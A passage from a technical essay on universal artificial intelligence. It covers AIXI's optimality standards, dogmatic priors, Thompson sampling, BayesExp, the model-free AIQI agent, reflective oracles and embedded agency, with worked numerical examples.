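If the missing probability represents ignorance instead of death, the agent can value each policy by the worst outcome consistent with what it knows. Wyeth and Hutter show that the two readings give the same value when zero is a possible reward and no reward is negative, because the worst outcome is then that every later reward is zero. The readings differ in the example where the two actions give rewards of 1 and 2, if 1 is the lowest possible reward. The worst outcome after the predictions run out is then a reward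 of 1 at each step. Under the ignorance reading, always taking action 2 has a value of 4/3, so the agent prefers it to action 1. Neither reading is clearly right, so it is unclear which action AIXI should choose.

### AIXI as a definition of intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use this measure to place AI systems on a scale that runs from human-level systems, through systems that outperform large groups of human experts, to AIXI as the upper limit.

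They caution that this limit does not mean AIXI earns the most reward in every environment, and a specialized method may beat it on a particular set of tests. AIXI also learns as it acts, so they argue that a fair comparison with a trained language model would first give AIXI the same training data.

No agent can score higher than AIXI on the scale, because the score uses the same kind of weighted average that AIXI maximizes. This result restates AIXI's Bayes-optimality and is not independent evidence that the score measures intelligence well. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that performance across all computable worlds may not be the right measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. They also note that AIXI is not computable, so it lies outside its own class of hypotheses and cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI.

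## Where AIXI's guarantees fail

AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can predict its own future correctly and still never learn that another policy is better. With some priors, it settles on a suboptimal policy from the first step.

In the previous section's example, the agent chooses between action a, which always gives 0.5, and action b, which gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and the agent gives a weight of 1/20 to the environment in which b gives 1. If we scale values so that a reward of 1 on every step is worth 1, always taking a is worth 0.5. Trying b once, and switching to a if b gives 0, is worth 1/20 + 19/20 × 0.45, or about 0.48. So the agent takes a, receives the 0.5 it would get in either environment, and faces the same choice again with the same beliefs. If b would in fact give 1, the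 agent gets half of the available reward forever without making a bad forecast.

### The dogmatic prior

A badly chosen prior can make AIXI behave in almost any way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, take any computable policy π and construct a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI follows π because it expects any departure to lead to zero reward forever:

1. Start with an ordinary universal prior ξ. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure.
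2. Choose a small number ε and let the new prior be ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It still gives every environment in the class a positive weight.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights, which stay at 1 to ε.
4. With rewards between 0 and 1, a departure is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Its expected value is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If following π is worth more than ε, AIXI follows π.

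Suppose π is "do nothing", its expected value is 0.02, and ε is 0.01. Every other action then has an expected value below 0.01, so AIXI does nothing, even in a world where pressing a button would give a reward of 1 on every later step. It can switch to another action only if the expected value of doing nothing falls to 0.01 or less.

As a predictor, ξ′ is nearly as good as ξ. It gives every series of percepts at least 1/200 of the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss exceeds ξ's by at most ln 200, or about 5.3. A bad universal machine therefore increases a predictor's loss by only a bounded amount, but it can make AIXI miss almost all the reward it could have earned. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

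They also show that AIXI can do badly even when it is rewarded 1 for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence. If π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI's average reward at 1/3, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. An agent that counts only its next reward avoids this problem, because the prior discourages departures from π only by predicting low rewards later.

The dogmatic agent has a single prior and updates by conditionalization, so it is coherent and, by the previous section's argument against sure losses, cannot be Dutch-booked. Yet π could be a policy of paying 1.20 every day for a ticket on some claim and a ticket on its opposite, which together pay 1, as long as the agent has enough other income. The agent would then lose 0.20 every day. This is not a Dutch book, because the agent does not think that refusing the tickets would leave it better off in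 every environment. In ν, it would lose all its future reward if it refused.

Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes AIXI indifferent between all actions for a fixed lifetime of m steps. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, the first m bits of every program specify which of the agent's actions the universal machine flips before the environment receives them. Every pattern of flips is equally likely, so the environment receives every series of actions with the same probability whatever the agent does. All policies therefore have the same expected reward.

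The indifferent machine needs m extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, which is a good reason to reject it as unnatural when m is large. The dogmatic machine is harder to reject on these grounds, because it needs only seven extra bits when ε = 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine's programs on an ordinary machine takes more bits, because the translator has to describe π, but a policy like "do nothing" has a short description.

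### Standards that every policy can meet

The Legg–Hutter intelligence score also depends on the prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when the score is computed with an ordinary prior. Changing the scoring prior can also raise or lower the score of a fixed agent. Suppose the scoring prior gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while a policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter prove that every computable policy, including "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible score under some universal prior.

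Pareto optimality avoids weights altogether. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy does:

1. Suppose some policy ρ did at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history h.
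2. Consider an environment that always produces the percepts in h, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other.
3. In this environment π earns more than ρ, which contradicts the assumption.

The environment in step 2 is computable even if π is not, because a program for it needs only the finite history h and one action. The class of all computable environments is so large that every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal in it. Pareto optimality is therefore no evidence that AIXI acts well.

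### Why AIXI stops experimenting

Asymptotic optimality is a more demanding standard, which requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best possible in every environment in the class. The shortfall is the difference between the best possible expected future reward and the agent's.

A small example shows how AIXI can fail to meet this standard. Action a always gives a reward of 0.5. Action b either never gives a reward or gives a reward of 1 every time from some step k onward. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to "never" and weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It again discounts by 0.9 per step, so testing b is worthwhile only if the chance that it gives a reward is at least 1/11.

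Suppose b never pays. A failed test at step 4 rules out all the starting steps up to 4 and lowers the agent's probability that b will ever pay to 1/17. The agent never tests b again. Now suppose b starts to pay just after the agent's last test. Up to that point the agent sees what it would have seen if b never paid, so it makes the same choices and takes a from then on, and its shortfall stays at 0.5.

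Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI has the same weakness under a universal prior. According to Leike and Hutter, he showed that in some computable environments AIXI's shortfall doesn't approach zero, even when averaged over time.

If b never yields a reward, each test reduces the agent's value by 0.05 at the moment it takes b. An agent with a fixed rule must either stop testing and risk missing the change, or suffer this loss infinitely often. If it tested only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its average loss would approach zero even though the individual losses would continue, so researchers distinguish several versions of the standard.

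| Standard | What it requires | Who meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy |
| Highest Legg–Hutter score | The highest expected reward under a chosen prior | AIXI, if the score uses AIXI's own prior |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average shortfall over time approaches zero with probability 1 | BayesExp, but not AIXI |
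| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected shortfall approaches zero | Thompson sampling |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall itself approaches zero with probability 1 | No deterministic policy |

### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by acting on randomly chosen hypotheses. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover almost all of the discount weight, then draws again. In the example at the start of this section, about one draw in twenty would select the environment in which b yields reward. The agent would then take b and learn whether it does.

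Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that this agent's expected shortfall approaches zero in every environment in the class. The class must be countable and must include the true environment with positive weight, but the other weights don't matter. The main idea of the proof is as follows:

1. The agent's beliefs settle down with probability 1. An environment that keeps a substantial weight keeps a substantial chance of being the one drawn, so the agent goes on trying that environment's best policy.
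2. These trials would expose any environment that was wrong about the results. The environments that keep their weight therefore agree closely with the truth about one another's best policies, including the best policy for the true environment.
3. Let ρ be such an environment. Following ρ's best policy is really worth about what ρ predicts. By ρ's own standards that is at least as much as the truly best policy is worth, and ρ is nearly right about that policy too.

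The expected shortfall approaches zero because experiments that lose reward become less and less likely, but they never stop. Leike and colleagues describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 0.5 each time, while the other must be taken twice in a row to reach a path that might one day open. If the path is still closed after the first step, the agent would do best to turn back, but it follows the policy it drew and takes the second step too. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning back is worth 0.45 and continuing is worth at most 0.405. The agent makes this mistake infinitely often with probability 1, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

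Leike and colleagues also studied regret, the total reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. In general, regret can grow in proportion to time, because one early mistake may be permanent. They therefore assumed recoverability, which means that an agent can start badly, switch to the best policy and regain almost everything, with the remaining loss approaching zero over time. Under this assumption and some conditions on discounting, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time, so its average reward approaches the best policy's average.

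Recoverability is a strong assumption if the discount factor is fixed. The agent then never looks further ahead as it ages, so the environment must let it recover faster and faster. If the discount rule instead makes the agent look further ahead as it ages, the assumption holds in every finite-state environment where the agent can always get from any state to any other, even if it can't see which state it is in.

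Neither theorem bounds how long convergence takes, and Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward before then. Suppose a visible button always gives a reward of 0.99, and one of a thousand other buttons gives 1 while the rest give 0. Over a thousand steps, an agent that stays with the visible button loses 10 compared with one that knows the right button. Thompson sampling loses about 500, because it tries about 500 of the other buttons before finding the right one.

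### Exploration and traps

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds exploration phases to a Bayes-optimal agent, during which it ignores reward and chooses the actions it expects to reveal the most about the environment. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of universal machine in the prior, provided that its planning horizon grows more slowly than its age. It explores the whole class of environments, whereas Thompson sampling tries only policies that would be optimal in some environment.

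Thorough exploration is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must take actions that it considers very likely to lose it a great deal of reward. Leike and colleagues criticize asymptotic optimality in general for the same reason, since an asymptotically optimal agent has to enter every trap in case it contains something valuable.

An agent can also be asymptotically optimal after falling into a trap it can't escape. Suppose jumping off a cliff leads to zero reward forever. After the jump, every action earns zero, so no action falls short of the best available. An agent that jumped on its first step would therefore be asymptotically optimal. AIXI, with a sensible prior, would not jump. So I don't think AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal proves that it acts worse than the agents that are.

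### An agent without a model of the world

Thompson sampling and BayesExp both reason about whole environments. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduced an agent in February 2026 that does not. Their AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, predicts only how much reward will follow each action:

1. For past steps, it calculates the discounted total of the next H rewards and rounds it down to one of M levels.
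2. A Bayesian mixture, like Solomonoff's but over ways of predicting these totals, forecasts the total that would follow each available action.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest forecast, except on a small fraction of steps, when it acts at random.

The totals for the most recent steps are not yet known because they depend on future rewards. Kim and Lee therefore use several predictors in rotation, each recording totals only at widely spaced steps.

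For any tolerance ε, suitable settings provably make AIQI's shortfall settle at ε or below with probability 1. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this in every environment if ε is less than 1/4. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires random actions on at most one step in a thousand, totals taken over 66 steps, and at least a thousand levels.

AIQI never stops taking those random actions, so traps remain a problem. If one of two actions is jumping off the cliff, AIQI has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of jumping at random on each step, so its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is below 1%. The theorem still holds because the shortfall is zero after the fall.

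AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's experience. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy's value approaches the best possible on histories that another agent produced, AIXI's does too. Kim and Lee show that AIQI's value can fail to do so, because AIQI learns how well an action turned out when the other agent chose what came next. For example, a chess opening may look hopeless in a beginner's games even though a strong player would win with it.

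The same proof technique fixes an earlier result about Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent that predicts both its environment and its own actions. According to Kim and Lee, the original optimality proof relied on an unjustified assumption. They remove the assumption by adding random exploration.

The theorems about AIQI also require a substantial assumption, that its mixture includes the true probabilities of its future rewards. These probabilities depend on what AIQI itself will do.

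### How far AIXI is from computable

AIXI's forecasts are limit computable, like M's, but its choices can be harder to compute. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that exact AIXI may be one level above limit computable, so that an algorithm could converge on the right action only if it had a list of which programs halt.

Ties are one source of difficulty. If two actions have equal or nearly equal values, an algorithm may favor first one and then the other as its estimates improve. If the values are exactly equal, its choice may never settle. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can avoid this by keeping its current choice until another action looks better by more than ε/2. Once all its estimates are accurate enough, it stops switching, so its choice is limit computable.

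A computable policy can score as close to AIXI as one likes. Leike and Hutter point out that a policy could store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and do anything afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the total weight, so such a policy scores within 0.01 of AIXI. If there are two possible percepts, the table has about 18 trillion entries. Some program contains the right table, but the argument gives no practical way to find it.

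Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers and relies on proofs about their performance. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action. Genewein and colleagues judge the existing approximations to AIXI impractical. In principle, more computing power and data improve the approximations' scores, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power to keep improving steadily.

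### The grain of truth problem

AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class, so realizability fails in a world that contains another AIXI, and the convergence theorems no longer apply.

Game theorists met the same difficulty before AIXI existed. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives some weight to what the others actually do. Kalai and Lehrer called this weight a grain of truth. The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from it.

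Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Consider the strategies that cooperate until some step t and defect afterwards, or defect forever as soon as anyone defects. One of these strategies is a best response whatever a player believes about which of them the opponent is using. But this class is tiny and works for only one known game.

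The class of all computable strategies is too small in another way. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A Bayesian player who gives weight to every computable opponent learns to predict each of them. By Putnam's argument, such a player can't be computable, so its strategy is outside the class. A second player of the same kind therefore gives that strategy no weight.

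### Reflective oracles

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A program can use the oracle to test whether another program, or the program itself, outputs a given symbol with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

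Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer is wrong, because the program always does the opposite. The only consistent oracle answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

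If a program might run forever without an output, the oracle also divides the missing probability among the possible symbols. The programs therefore yield proper probability measures, and an algorithm can list them all. An agent that queries the oracle to find which action has the higher expected reward is itself a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to its own class of hypotheses.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use this to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy and a best response for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such priors converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. In matching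 pennies, which has no equilibrium without randomness, the players end up randomizing even though Bayesian decision theory does not require them to.

For unknown games, the players use Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game, for any ε above zero, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response approaches 1. The strategies are limit computable because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, as a 2016 paper showed. They say that the 2016 paper was the first to solve the grain of truth problem, but that it did not fully formulate or prove a solution for Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian players.

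A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can model other agents like itself, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that it is also easier to approximate than the original. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

### Agents inside their world

Reflective oracles let an agent represent other agents like itself, but the agent may still treat its own choices as coming from outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. A real agent is part of its world. It has no fixed boundary through which all influence passes, and it is smaller than the world it must model. It can also examine and change itself, and it is made of parts that can fail or be altered.

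They use a choice between a 5-dollar note and a 10-dollar note to illustrate one difficulty. Suppose an agent knows its own program and chooses by searching for proofs about what each action would lead to. It may find a valid proof that taking the 5 yields 5 dollars and taking the 10 yields nothing, and so take the 5. The statement "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic because the agent doesn't take the 10, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Like the dogmatic agent, it avoids the better action because of a belief it never tests, but this belief comes from correct logic.

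Wyeth and Hutter tested a direct way to make AIXI part of its world. Their "joint AIXI" treats actions and percepts as one sequence and uses Solomonoff's prior to predict both. The agent's actions then count as evidence about which program is running the world.

Many researchers had assumed that joint AIXI would fail to learn to predict its environment, and Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can fail. In their example, the environment repeats each action back as a reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts approaches zero, while the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns stays above a fixed positive number. The proof uses the result of Lattimore and colleagues that M can fail to learn that every second bit copies the one before. Normalizing the prior also helps here, because joint AIXI then learns to predict any deterministic computable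 environment, whatever actions occur.

Both results concern prediction under the worst possible series of actions. Joint AIXI might never choose the series on which it fails, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open how well it would behave in practice. They also leave open whether normalization is enough for environments that involve chance.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each agent forms beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, so its own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

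In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent may prefer to cooperate if it expects its opponent to make the same choice as itself. Suppose both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores higher if the opponent's choice is fixed. But if the agent expects its opponent to make the same choice with probability q, its expected score is 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should reason this way, since its choice does not cause the opponent's.

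The paper proves that if an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agent's predictions converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs. Reflective oracles make it possible to satisfy this condition for a class that includes every computable universe. The paper also proves that an agent with a Solomonoff-style prior always expects some similarity between itself and its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents.

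Groups of these agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal under its own beliefs. Those beliefs need to be accurate only about what actually happens. Two identical agents that always defect could therefore each keep believing that the other would defect even if they themselves cooperated, and neither would ever see evidence to the contrary.
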